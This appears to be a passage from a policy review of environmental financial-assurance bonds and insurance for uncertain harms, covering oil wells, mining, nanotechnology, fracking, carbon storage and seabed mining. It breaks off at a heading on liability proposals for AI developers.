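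A bond can also change in steps. Irish companies already revise their accident assessments, typically every three years, according to AWN Consulting's *Environmental Liabilities Risk Assessment (ELRA) and Closure Restoration and Aftercare Management Plans*. Costanza and Cornwell's bond starts high and comes down, which may keep small companies out. Starting low and raising the bond later would be easier for companies but would protect the public less at first.

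A better version might limit both the activity and the bond at first. A regulator could let a company make ten tonnes of a new solvent with a $10 million bond, and allow a hundred tonnes only after further tests and a larger bond. The limit would make the worst case smaller, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely entirely on forecasting it. The company would give up early sales, and the regulator would have to check that it kept to the limit. The 2017 guide by Bradley and colleagues describes how such limits can fail at waste sites, where an operator may stockpile more than its permit allows and then abandon the site, leaving too little money to clear it. Limiting production helps only if a smaller quantity does less harm and the harm appears before the company expands.

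## What existing bond requirements have achieved

Nearly every environmental bond now in force pays for work that will certainly be needed, such as plugging an oil well or replanting a mine. The record of these bonds therefore shows how well regulators can collect, hold and return money, but it is much less informative about bonds for harm that may never happen. A few American rules and decisions come closer to the worst-case bond, but none is a full version.

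### The closest existing schemes

The existing requirement closest to a bond for worst-case harm is probably the federal rule for offshore oil platforms and pipelines, which Boyd describes in his 2001 review. An operator has to show that it can pay for a spill, and the amount depends on the facility's location and its "worst-case" discharge of oil. Boyd puts that discharge at roughly four times what would escape on the first day of an uncontrolled leak. The required amounts range from $10 million to $150 million, and facilities that could spill no more than 1,000 barrels are exempt.

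This is a bond against an uncertain accident, and its size is based on a bad outcome. But an operator can meet the rule with insurance or by proving its own wealth, so it may not have to set any money aside. The rule also caps the amount at $150 million, far less than the damage a large spill can do. In 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for 87 days, and the spill cost the company more than $60 billion, over 400 times the cap. BP could afford to pay, but a company with only the required $150 million would have left almost the whole bill to other people.

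A 1998 decision by the Interior Board of Land Appeals, which hears disputes about federal land, followed the logic of the worst-case bond more closely. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had approved a project without knowing how it would affect the groundwater. The board thought BLM should have required a bond large enough to cover that uncertainty, and could have reduced it if further studies settled the matter. This is very close to what Perrings proposed, but the ruling concerned only one site. Boyd cites it to show how opponents of a project can use environmental review to get a bond imposed.

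In 1992 South Carolina's environmental agency also asked for $33 million of insurance against injury and property damage, and a $132 million trust fund for clean-up, closure and restoration, for a hazardous-waste landfill whose future harm was uncertain. The landfill's owner and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, then fought over the amounts. The case was still in the courts in 2000, more than a decade after the agency issued its first draft in 1989.

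### Boyd's case for financial assurance

Boyd calls his review a "spirited defense" of financial assurance, and much of his argument is about cost. When Congress tightened the rules for oil-carrying ships in 1990, the industry warned that insurance would cost seven to nine times as much, and some predicted a total halt in maritime trade. Traditional ship insurers refused to provide the new guarantees, but specialist firms provided them instead. In 1996, two years after the rule took effect, shipowners paid about $70 million in premiums, compared with a worst-case forecast of $450 million a year.

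Other kinds of assurance were cheap too. Boyd found that environmental bonds generally cost 1 to 3 per cent of their face value a year. Offshore operators could get $35 million of cover for about $35,000, or 0.1 per cent. At that price, an insurer would expect to lose money if it had to pay the full amount more than once in a thousand years of cover. Sellers could charge so little because they had decades of experience with oil platforms and because the rule limited their losses. Sellers of an unlimited bond on a new technology would have neither that experience nor that limit.

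Sellers were much less willing to offer cover when they couldn't tell how much they might owe. Boyd cites a 1994 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which found that 44 per cent of waste companies that had looked for pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991 had been refused at least once. Boyd blames this mostly on new laws that made companies liable for old pollution, and he expects such shortages to pass as insurers learn. Insurance for fuel tanks supports his view, since the average premium for a sound tank fell from about $1,000 a year in 1989 to $400 in the mid-1990s. But insurers could learn about tanks because there were hundreds of thousands of them and many had leaked.

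Regulators often required bonds that were too small. In Pennsylvania, reclaiming an acre of land after coal mining cost an average of $6,200 in the mid-1980s, but the average bond was $730. Companies had failed to reclaim 67 per cent of the acres that needed bonds. Regulators often relied on cost estimates from the companies themselves, which had a reason to guess low. An EPA study found that 89 out of 100 facilities had underestimated the cost of closing their landfills, by about $450 million in total. Regulators should expect companies to be at least as optimistic about the worst effects of a new chemical as they were about the cost of covering a landfill with soil and grass.

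Returning the money also causes disputes, even for ordinary earthworks. Companies in Pennsylvania contested the state's decisions about release for 66 per cent of mined acres, according to evidence given to Congress in 1986. The hearing board sided with the state every time, but took 16 months on average. The state lost a case in 1992, after it refused to return a coal company's bond because polluted water was coming out of the ground nearby. The board held that the state had no right to keep the money because it hadn't proved that the water was connected to the mine. Under a worst-case bond, the company would have had to prove that the water was not connected to the mine.

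Boyd found little sign that governments confiscate bonds unfairly, a fear that Shogren and his colleagues raised. Clear criteria and independent courts protect the company. This protection is weaker for harm that nobody understands, because the criteria for releasing a bond would be much harder to write in advance.

Boyd concludes that assurance rules significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though his evidence on deterrence is weaker than his evidence on price. He shows that companies without enough assurance abandon their sites, and argues that sureties and insurers will watch their clients because their own money is at stake. But he doesn't compare companies that had to post bonds with similar companies that didn't, and he acknowledges that many of the largest obligations, such as leaks from old landfills, had not yet come due.

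### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas later provided that comparison. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a law that required every oil and gas producer in the state to post a bond or similar security. The legislature passed it in June 2001, and companies had to comply when they next renewed their annual operating licences, starting in March 2002.

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns each company its renewal month. One company might therefore have needed a bond in March 2002 while a similar one had until February 2003. This let Boomhower compare the output of companies with and without bonds in the same month, when oil prices and other market conditions were the same for both. Companies with different renewal months had similar output and numbers of leases before the law, so the order in which they had to comply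 was close to random.

Texas sets the size of the bond by the number of wells a company has, as the Texas Observer explains in *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Under the 2001 law, a company could cover up to ten wells with $25,000, up to 99 wells with $50,000, and any larger number with $250,000. These amounts are small for a big producer, but many Texas producers are tiny. Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that a fifth of them had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. For those companies, even the smallest bond equaled about a year's revenue or more.

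Many companies left the industry. The table shows the share of established companies that left in the year before the rule and in the year it took effect. It also shows orphan wells, which are wells that departing companies abandoned for the state to plug.

| | Before the bond rule | During or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies leaving in a year, all sizes | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Companies leaving in a year, smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
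| Companies leaving in a year, largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing companies | About 0.08 | About 0.025 |
| Orphan wells left by departing companies each month | About 16 | About 3 |

After allowing for oil prices and trends, Boomhower estimates that the bond requirement raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. The rate fell to 5.5 per cent the following year and stayed at or below 6 per cent for the rest of the decade, which suggests that the weakest companies had already left.

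The state lost little oil production as a result. Becoming bonded cut output by about 5 per cent among the smallest 80 per cent of companies, but most of that production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the year of the change, 12.8 per cent of the best leases held by smaller companies went to a new operator, compared with 3.9 per cent in the years around it. The production that stopped altogether was mainly high-cost and may have done more harm than good.

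Safety improved as well. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent across the state, and by a third among the smallest 80 per cent of companies. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The fall in blowouts is particularly relevant here because a blowout is an uncertain accident, while the bond was mainly meant to pay for plugging wells.

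The estimates for exit, orphan wells and safety compare Texas before and after the law, so they are less reliable than the estimate for output, which compares companies with and without bonds in the same month. Boomhower also measures the change in violations and blowouts starting in June 2001, nine months before the first company had to comply. Companies may have become more careful early because a surety would look at their records, but something else that changed that summer could also explain the result. He checked the Railroad Commission's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural, such as allowing companies to file for permits electronically.

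He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had a similar oil industry and didn't change its rules at the same time. The estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 per cent, but still large. The blowout figures cover whole states, so they can't show which companies became safer.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from companies taking more care. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), many small drillers cut production and those with the worst records left the market. Replacing a careless company with a careful one protects groundwater as well as reforming the careless one would. But replacement requires a careful company ready to take over, which an industry with only a handful of firms may not have.

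The bonds seem to have worked mostly by screening which companies could operate. By Boyd's figures, plugging an orphan well cost an average of $5,400 around 2001, so $25,000 would have plugged all the wells of a company that owned four. A company with 1,000 wells posted only $250 for each. The rule was therefore stricter for the smallest companies than for the largest, which fits the pattern of exits. This shows that a modest bond can change an industry if some companies cannot find anyone to vouch for them, but not that raising the amount to the worst case would improve safety further.

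### Bonds that don't cover the bill

The law reduced abandonment, but Texas still pays to plug many wells. Bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to a report published by the Pulitzer Center (2021). In New Mexico, they would have covered 18 per cent of the cost of plugging the state's orphan wells. The Pulitzer Center also reported that Texas expected to pay $303 million to clean up about 6,000 wells. That is around $50,000 per well, more than nine times the average plugging cost in Boyd's review.

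Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reported that the Railroad Commission's estimate had reached a record $202 million. This "record" is lower than the 2021 figure, so the two totals must measure different things and don't show a trend. Cowan attributes the rise to more orphan wells, deeper wells and higher costs. A bond amount fixed in dollars by law doesn't adjust for any of these.

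The gap is wider on federal land. The GAO found in 2019 that companies had posted an average of $2,122 for each well. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, applied that average to the 89,350 federal wells on record in 2022, which gives total bonds of about $190 million. It then compared the total with three possible costs of cleaning up a well:

| Cost per well | Total cost | Share that bonds would cover |
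|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $3.1 billion | 6.1% |
| $71,000 | $6.3 billion | 3.0% |
| $200,000 | $17.9 billion | 1.1% |

Public Citizen itself gives the first share as 6.5 per cent, apparently because it divided the bonds by the unfunded part of the cost instead of the full cost, but the difference is too small to matter. The range of costs is realistic, since NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000.

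These figures overstate the likely cost to taxpayers, because many companies will plug their own wells. But bonds matter most when companies fail to do so, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 15,913 documented orphan wells on federal and tribal land by the end of 2021. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reported that, according to the states' own data, cleaning up their wells would cost $151.3 billion if the work fell to government. ProPublica expects the real cost to be higher because some states leave part of the pollution out of their estimates.

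Federal bonds were so small partly because the government had not raised the minimum for more than 60 years. In 2024 the Biden administration increased the minimum for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000. At $71,000 a well, the new minimum would pay to clean up about two wells.

A company can also pass its obligations to another company less able to meet them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, especially low-revenue wells, which are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The new owners produce about as much as the old ones would have, but they are less likely to plug the wells. In Texas in 2002, by contrast, the bond rule pushed wells towards larger companies. A regulator can prevent sales to companies less able to meet the obligations by refusing to approve a sale until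 the buyer has posted its own bond for their full cost.

### Where the money is and when it arrives

Two companies with the same nominal assurance of $100 million can leave the public with very different amounts when they fail, depending on the form of assurance. The weakest form is the self-bond, also called self-demonstration, in which a company passes a financial test and sets no money aside. A parent company's guarantee has a similar weakness, because the parent can fail along with its subsidiary.

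Companies like self-bonds because they cost almost nothing. But a regulator holding one has no particular asset to draw on when the company goes bankrupt, and must compete with banks and other creditors for whatever is left. The legal scholars Joshua Macey and Jackson Salovaara estimated in 2019 that four of the largest American coal producers had used bankruptcy to escape about $1.9 billion of clean-up obligations since 2012.

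The result of a financial test can also go out of date quickly. Dow Corning, a chemical company, went from an AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995 because of lawsuits over breast implants. It then tried to pass the test for a hazardous-waste site in Michigan by leaving the cost of those lawsuits out of its accounts, and the state refused. Boyd notes that under the federal rules a company had until 90 days after the end of its financial year to report that it no longer passed, and another 120 days to find a replacement. If its finances collapsed in January, the regulator might wait some nineteen months for better security, and by then no surety would be willing to cover the company.

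Buying assurance from someone else is safer, but it can still fail. Between 1982 and 1986, ten to fifteen sureties that backed coal-mine bonds became insolvent, leaving $36 million of bonds unfunded. Regulators have also been careless with paperwork. Some banks released money from trust funds without the required approval, and some letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the company doesn't, expired.

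When the money is set aside matters as much as the type of instrument. EPA auditors found that a significant number of hazardous-waste sites had closed or gone bankrupt with their trust funds only partly filled. The most secure arrangement is a fund that is full before work begins and legally separated, or "ring-fenced", from the company's other assets so that creditors cannot reach it.

Posting a bond fully in cash also strains a company's finances the most, as Wyoming's smaller oil producers have found. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) describes M&K Oil, a family company that has had to post its bonds entirely in cash, which can use up money it needs for daily operations. If such a company pays 10 per cent a year for its capital and earns 3 per cent on the deposit, a $150,000 bond costs it $10,500 a year. That is seven times the $1,500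 a large competitor might pay for the same bond from a surety charging 1 per cent.

Coal companies had a similar problem in the 1980s, when sureties became more cautious. The GAO reported in 1988 that bonds had become much harder to get and required large amounts of collateral, and that small and medium-sized operators faced a liquidity crisis. In an earlier report on mining in national forests, the GAO had found no case where the cost of a guarantee stopped anyone from mining. Liquidity therefore seems to matter most when the bond is large compared with the company or when sureties are cautious. Both would usually be true of a worst-case bond on a new activity.

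### Western Australia's pooled fund

Western Australia dealt with the liquidity problem by giving up most individual bonds. Each mining company used to guarantee its own clean-up, usually through a bank. Since July 2014, most have instead paid a yearly levy into the state's Mining Rehabilitation Fund. The levy is 1 per cent of the estimated cost of restoring the land a company has disturbed, and companies with estimates of A$50,000 or less pay nothing. The state can still demand a bond from an operator it considers risky.

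A company with A$100 million of restoration to do pays a levy of A$1 million a year. A surety charging Boyd's 1 to 3 per cent would cost it A$1 million to A$3 million, so the levy isn't much cheaper than a good surety. Its main advantage is that the company doesn't have to offer collateral or use up its bank credit, and pays the same rate however creditworthy it is. The company still has to restore the land itself, and it never gets the levy back. It also still has an incentive to restore land early, because doing so lowers the next year's payment.

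The fund gives the public less protection than bonds do against any one large failure. A bond for A$100 million is available from the first day, whereas the fund contains only what companies have paid in so far. If the total restoration cost stayed the same, twelve years of levies would come to 12 per cent of it, before any interest or spending. For ten mines that each need A$100 million of work, that would be A$120 million, enough to restore one mine but not two.

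This is a reasonable bet if mines fail one at a time and the state has many of them. It is riskier if a fall in the price of iron ore or nickel bankrupts several companies in the same year. For a worst-case harm of $1 billion, a 1 per cent levy would cost a company $10 million a year, a fifth of the carrying cost of the cash deposit in the earlier example. But if only four companies paid it, the fund would need 25 years without a disaster to collect the $1 billion.

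## Legal scholarship on the burden of proof and on new technologies

A worst-case bond reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company has to show that damage has not happened or will be smaller than the regulator feared. This differs from a mining company in Western Australia proving that it has restored a hillside, which an inspector can check by walking over it. Legal scholars have discussed the reversal, and several have suggested bonds for new technologies, but it works badly when harm takes decades to appear.

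### What the company has to prove

People who sue a company must prove that it harmed them, whereas under Costanza and Cornwell's scheme the company would have to convince a quasi-judicial body that it should get its bond back. This body would use the latest independent scientific information, so the company's own studies would not be the only evidence. A law on bonds would have to settle who must produce evidence, how convincing it must be, and when the decision becomes final.

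The burden of producing evidence determines who loses when there is no evidence either way. Suppose a company sells a spray-on coating that contains a new kind of nanoparticle, less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, and nobody has studied what the particles do in people's lungs. Buyers who sue the company will lose because they have no evidence. But if the company has posted a bond and wants it back, it will lose for the same reason, so it has an incentive to pay for a study.

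The standard of proof determines how sure the decision-maker must be. Costanza and Cornwell point out that an 80 per cent chance that Cain killed his brother is not enough to convict him, yet many scientific studies end with this kind of result. If the quasi-judicial body required near-certainty, it would not release the bond on an 80 per cent chance that the coating was harmless.

A low standard can make the bond almost useless. Suppose that ten of 100 new coatings will cause lung disease. A laboratory study passes 81 of the 90 harmless coatings and two of the ten harmful ones. The table shows what happens to the bonds under three standards.

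| How sure the body must be that a coating is harmless | Bonds returned | Harmful coatings left with no bond | Harmless coatings still bonded |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 per cent | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 95 per cent | 83 | 2 | 9 |
| More than 99 per cent | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Under the 50 per cent standard, which civil courts commonly use, every company gets its money back. Even among the 17 coatings that fail the study, nine are harmless, so each is slightly more likely to be harmless than not. Under the 99 per cent standard, no company gets its money back, because two of the 83 coatings that pass are harmful, which makes each only about 98 per cent likely to be harmless. Raising the standard shifts the losses from mistakes from the public to the companies. In a real case, nobody would know that ten coatings in a hundred were harmful, so the body could not calculate how likely a coating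 was to be harmless.

The time limit determines how long the company bears the burden of proof. If a bond expires after ten years unless the regulator can show harm, the company gets its money back then even if it has proved nothing. Anyone who falls ill later has no bond to claim against.

Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, an article proposing bonds for nanotechnology, recognises that much depends on how plausible a regulator would have to show a worst case to be before demanding a bond, and on who would have to prove what before the regulator returned it. But he thinks regulators would have an easier job than they do now, however legislators answered these questions. He compares the bonds with a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos products. The agency had worked on the ban for ten years, and the court still found its evidence insufficient.

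### Proving that nothing happened

The main objection to reversing the burden of proof is that a company often cannot prove the absence of harm, even if its product is safe. Suppose 100,000 people use the coating, and the $200 million bond would pay for 100 serious cases of lung disease at $2 million each. About 6,000 of these people would get lung disease anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 150. A hundred extra cases would be too few to distinguish from this variation, so neither the company nor the victims could prove whether the coating had caused any disease.

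In this situation, whoever has the burden of proof loses, no matter how long everyone waits. Reversing the burden protects the victims if the coating is harmful, but the company loses its deposit even if the coating is harmless. A bond can encourage research, but some questions are too hard for any affordable study to answer.

Delay causes a different problem. Suppose the disease appears thirty years after someone uses the coating, and the company sells it for ten years. The first people fall ill in year 31 and the last in year 40. When sales stop in year ten, the company's safety record is perfect, just as it would be if the coating were harmless. The regulator can keep the $200 million for another thirty years or return it before anyone could have fallen ill.

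American regulators already return some bonds too early, even when the possible failure is much easier to see than lung disease. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who destroys a wetland may have to build a new one elsewhere. Since 2008, the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the permits, has required financial assurance that the new wetland will meet performance standards. Bork and Hirokawa (2023) explain in *Reallocating Environmental Risk* that these assurances generally last only five to ten years, which they consider too short to determine whether the wetland will work as intended. If it dries out or loses its wildlife in year fifteen, the bond will usually have been returned already and can't pay for repairs.

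Bork and Hirokawa don't count how many wetlands failed after the assurance ended, so we can't tell how much the early release costs the public. But they say built wetlands often fail to reproduce the water flows and biodiversity of natural ones. They want more use of bonds and insurance, including insurance on the fish passages that companies build at dams. If a passage didn't work, the insurance could pay for more construction or even for removing the dam.

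### Partial release, agreed tests and fixed terms

Supporters of bonds could reply to the objection that the regulator can return the bond in parts, agree in advance on tests that would release it, or hold it for a fixed term. The table applies these three replies to the coating, with a carrying cost of 5 per cent a year.

| Release rule | Total carrying cost | Money left when the first people fall ill |
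|---|---|---|
| The regulator keeps the full bond for 40 years | $400 million | $200 million |
| The bond has a fixed term of ten years | $100 million | Nothing |
| The coating passes an agreed test in year three, and the regulator returns everything | $30 million | Nothing |
| The regulator returns $120 million in year three and the rest as the danger passes | $160 million | $80 million |

Partial release works best here because scientists can learn something about a slow disease before it appears. In the last row, the company shows within three years that most people's lungs clear the particles quickly, and the regulator lowers the worst case to $80 million. From year 31, the regulator returns a tenth of the remaining money each year, as each year's buyers pass the thirty-year mark in good health. But the company still has to leave money on deposit for three decades after its last sale,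 and the plan works only if somebody knows that the delay is thirty years rather than fifty.

An agreed test would protect the company from a regulator that can always ask for one more study. Both sides would know in advance that, for example, a clean two-year inhalation study in rats would release half of the bond. However, they would have to choose the test when they knew least about the product. If the product caused a disease in people but not in rats, the study would release the money anyway and leave the public with less protection. The regulator could reserve the right to change the test, but then the company would lose much of the certainty it wanted from the agreement.

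A fixed term is the easiest rule to administer, and it makes the bond much easier for a surety to price. It protects the public only if the term is longer than the delay before the harm appears, which for the coating means forty years. The later years add less to the cost than the early ones because companies discount future costs. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, holding the full bond for forty years costs about $119 million in today's money, and the first ten years account for $67 million of that, more than half.

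None of these rules helps with the hundred cases of disease that nobody can detect. Legislators would have to decide in advance who gets the money if the evidence never settles the question. For example, they could return half the bond to the company and spend the other half on medical care for everyone who used the coating. This would be a compromise for the sake of fairness, since half the bond would be the wrong amount whether or not the coating was harmful.

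### Kysar's case for bonds on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology was a good test for assurance bonds in 2010 because nobody knew much about its dangers or its benefits. Some people hoped that tiny devices would destroy cancer cells or clear blocked arteries, while others worried about companies releasing nanoparticles into rivers and soil. Kysar, following a 2007 proposal by the legal scholar Albert Lin, thought that bonds suited a technology this uncertain.

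Kysar begins with a long dispute in environmental law. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis want regulators to add up a rule's predicted effects before adopting it. They worry that regulation will have unintended consequences because markets are complicated and officials understand them poorly. But in Kysar's view, they also assume that officials can predict how a river or a climate will respond to pollution. He calls this "something like central planning for the environment" and remarks that the same people would hate central planning in the economy.

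Supporters of the precautionary principle, by contrast, know that nature is complicated and easy to damage, so they want companies to prove that new products are safe before selling them. But they tend to ignore how regulation can go wrong, for example when an industry gains influence over its regulator or when a ban keeps a useful medicine off the market.

Kysar uses "symmetric humility" to mean admitting that we understand both markets and nature poorly. A regulator who relies on cost-benefit analysis will tend to allow nanoparticles that turn out to be harmful, while one who follows a strict version of the precautionary principle will tend to block harmless ones. With a bond, the regulator doesn't have to predict whether the product will be useful, and the company can sell it straight away as long as it sets aside enough money for the worst plausible harm.

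The argument is attractive, but a bond of the wrong size brings back one mistake or the other. Kysar calls setting the amount the hardest part of the scheme and says regulators need new methods for describing uncertain threats.

Kysar also disagrees with economists who think that bonds work only when the value of the damage is well known. He thinks they treat scientific knowledge as something that regulators receive from outside. He thinks one purpose of the bond is to produce that knowledge, so it makes little sense to wait for good estimates before requiring one. He would base the initial bond on any worst case that is plausible enough and revise it later. This is reasonable if research can produce useful answers within a few years, but less reasonable for the coating's hundred undetectable cases.

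Kysar uses asbestos to show why timing matters. Critics of precaution ask whether it requires removing asbestos from old schools and hospitals, which would expose the workers who remove it. Kysar replies that people had long known the fibres were a health concern, and that a precautionary approach would have begun before builders used asbestos so widely. A bond might have helped then, because asbestos companies would have had to pay for research or go without the use of a large deposit. But asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, so an early bond with a ten-year term would have expired before most victims fell ill.

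### The historical record and the difficulties Kysar concedes

Kysar found the history of bonds less encouraging than the theory. In 1977, Congress required coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they had mined, but he calls the results "decidedly mixed", mainly because regulators were unwilling to ask for enough money. The record was worse for other kinds of mining. He cites a 1986 study by Congress's auditor of 556 mining operations for metals and other hard minerals on federal land in ten states, which found that only one operator had been required to post a bond.

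The Summitville mine in Colorado is his most expensive example. The company contaminated the water while using cyanide to extract metal from the ore. The clean-up cost more than $150 million, and the company's bond covered about $5 million, or roughly 3 per cent. Both the company and its parent went bankrupt and left the site to the state. In Indonesia, the government required bonds from logging companies but set them at a fraction of the cost of replanting the forest. Many companies forfeited the bonds instead of replanting.

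Like the oil-well bonds, these examples show governments setting bonds too low. They are not good evidence for or against Kysar's main claim, that a bond would make companies investigate unknown dangers, because the loggers and coal companies already knew what they had to do and found it cheaper not to.

Kysar concedes several other difficulties, including that sureties may be reluctant to guarantee bonds against slow and uncertain harm. He sees some advantage in this, because a surety might insist that the company do more research first. If no surety will guarantee the bond at a price the industry can bear, he regards that as "powerful evidence" that the possible harm is large compared with the benefits.

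This last step seems too quick. A surety might refuse to back a product because it knows nothing about it, and not only because it knows the product is dangerous. Research has found that insurers dislike ambiguous risks and charge extra for them. And a nanoparticle that cures a rare cancer could save many lives and still not earn enough to pay a surety's fee.

Kysar suggests that a company short of cash could use its deposit as security for a loan. The lender would then have to estimate how likely the worst case was, which would create another reason to study it. But the regulator would have first claim on the deposit, so the lender could count only on whatever remained after a disaster. If the product's potential harm were truly uncertain, the lender might value that remainder at nothing.

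He also leaves two questions about lawsuits open. The first is whether victims can still sue a company that has posted a bond. The second is whether, if the regulator has already taken $50 million from the bond for a harm, the company can deduct that amount from what a court orders it to pay for the same harm. Legislators could answer both in a sentence or two, but a company can't estimate its total exposure until they do.

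### Bonds for certain harms and insurance for uncertain ones

Dana and Wiseman (2014), in *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, would use bonds for a narrower set of harms. They wrote about hydraulic fracturing (fracking), in which companies pump water and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Like Kysar, they wanted to use what companies know about their own operations without stopping a valuable new industry, but they thought insurance was generally the better tool, especially for long-term risks.

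The familiar harms are relatively certain, because some companies will abandon their old wells or restore the land badly. Some states already required bonds to cover these harms, but the amounts were often small, such as $5,000 for a single well in Ohio.

Other harms are much less certain, such as groundwater pollution that people might discover long after the drilling has stopped and that nobody can connect to a particular accident. Dana and Wiseman point out that regulators typically return a bond when the operator shows that it has plugged the well, so the bond doesn't cover this kind of harm. Some regulators accept the operator's word that it has done the work. For later pollution, Dana and Wiseman would require every operator and each new owner of a well to buy insurance.

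Early (2015), a practising lawyer who advises mining and energy companies, responds to Dana and Wiseman in *Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don't*. As the title suggests, bonds would cover known risks and insurance would cover unknown ones. His comment concentrates on how surety bonds can deal with the more certain risks.

The choice between a bond and insurance also changes who has to prove what. Dana and Wiseman explain that state agencies normally treat bond money as available for clean-up unless the operator shows that it has plugged the well and restored the site. Under their insurance scheme, claimants must show that the insured company caused the contamination. The public therefore gets the benefit of the doubt about well-understood harms but not about poorly understood ones. A worst-case bond would extend it to both.

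Dana and Wiseman cite a survey of fracking lawsuits that found no victories for plaintiffs. They admit that insurance won't fully solve the problem of proving causation, but they expect it to help. Lawyers will bring more cases when there is money to collect, they argue, and courts may be readier to hold several companies responsible when all of them are insured. These predictions are reasonable, but they are not direct evidence that courts have behaved this way in fracking cases.

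If victims still can't prove their cases, the insurance will also do less to make companies careful, just as a bond does less when the regulator can't trace most leaks. An insurer that expects to pay for only one case in ten will offer a safer company only about a tenth of the discount it deserves.

Insurance has some advantages over a bond. One insurer can use the same capital to back many companies, so nobody has to lock up $200 million for each one. Insurers can also inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more. Dana and Wiseman cite a study by Yin, Kunreuther and White, which found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell dramatically in states that made petrol stations buy private insurance, though fuel tanks were a familiar risk.

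Dana and Wiseman reject the objection that nobody will insure a new industry. Like Boyd, they point to the oil-spill rules that Congress passed in 1990. Insurers later offered up to $1.5 billion of cover for offshore drilling, despite warnings that it would be unavailable. Several large insurers were also selling policies for fracking, but in 2012 Nationwide said that it wasn't comfortable covering the risks at a reasonable price. Industry analysts thought that a major pollution accident could require $200 million to $300 million of cover, but one broker knew of no single insurer selling even $100 million in the United States. Dana and Wiseman therefore propose that insurers share the risk through pools.

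For the nanoparticle coating, insurance would be much cheaper than a forty-year deposit if an insurer would sell it. A policy that covered harm from the ten years of sales could still pay when people fell ill in year 31. But it would pay nothing for the hundred cases hidden among 6,000 others, because no victim could prove that the coating had caused their illness. Under a worst-case bond, the company would not get its money back, because it couldn't prove that the coating had done no harm.

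### Storing carbon for centuries

Carbon storage has an even longer time horizon. A power station or factory captures its carbon dioxide and pumps it deep underground, where it has to stay for centuries. In *Environmental bonds and the challenge of long-term carbon sequestration*, Gerard and Wilson (2009) considered how bonds might work for these sites. They thought the technology could allow large cuts in emissions while the world continued to use fossil fuels.

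No company can promise to exist for centuries, and no surety is likely to guarantee that it will. Kysar reports that Gerard and Wilson expected sureties to stay away from long periods with considerable uncertainty. A cash deposit would avoid this problem but would be very expensive. At a carrying cost of 5 per cent a year, a $100 million deposit would cost a company $500 million over a century.

Kysar describes their solution as a phased system. The company first posts a bond. A pooled fund, paid for by the industry and managed by a public body, later replaces the bond, and eventually the public takes over all responsibility for the site. The public bears the risk in the end, but companies pay while they still exist and can do the most to prevent a leak.

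The plan suits carbon storage better than the coating. An operator can monitor the pressure underground from the first day, and engineers generally expect the risk of a leak to fall after injection stops, so the bond covers a period when problems are relatively likely to appear. The coating would cause no visible harm for thirty years, so the public might take over just before the first illnesses.

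Kysar also cites Gerard and Wilson for the view that a bond can be smaller than the cost of the worst case, because a company also has to worry about lawsuits and its reputation. This makes sense for a leak in year five but is much less convincing for one in year 150, when the company may no longer exist.

### The guarantee for deep-seabed mining

International officials are negotiating a similar guarantee for mining the deep ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, regulates seabed mining outside any country's jurisdiction. Companies want to collect metals there, but nobody knows from experience how several decades of commercial mining would affect life on the seabed.

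The draft that the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission issued in 2019 would require a company to lodge an "environmental performance guarantee" by the time it started production. The amount would reflect the likely cost of closing the mine (early, if necessary), removing the equipment, and then monitoring the site and managing any remaining environmental effects. The company could pay in instalments, and the Authority would return the money once the company had met these obligations.

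This bond would mostly cover known work, despite the uncertainty about deep-sea ecosystems, and would not have to cover the worst plausible damage. The 2019 draft provided for a separate Environmental Compensation Fund, which could pay for damage when the Authority couldn't recover the cost from the company or its sponsoring state. In *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area*, Wang, Wang and Pan found significant progress on the fund between the 2019 draft and the 2025 negotiating text. Together, the bond and the fund resemble Dana and Wiseman's combination of a bond for predictable work and shared money for unpredictable harm.

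The rules were still a draft in mid-2026. The Authority's Council, where member states negotiate the text, finished a second reading in 2025. But large parts of the text remained in brackets because governments had not agreed on them, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code*. Major issues were still unresolved after the Council met in March 2026. The International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026), a third revision dated 19 June, updated the draft for the Council's July session, but the Council's president stressed that it was not a new text.

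The 2019 draft also left the form and amount of the guarantee to separate guidelines. IISD's *ISA Advances Talks on Exploitation Framework for Deep Seabed* reports that in March 2026 the Council was still asking the Commission to identify which standards and guidelines had to be ready when the regulations were adopted. If the guidelines on the guarantee came later, governments could approve the rules before knowing how much money a mining company would have to put up.

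## Proposals to make AI developers show they can pay for catastrophic harm

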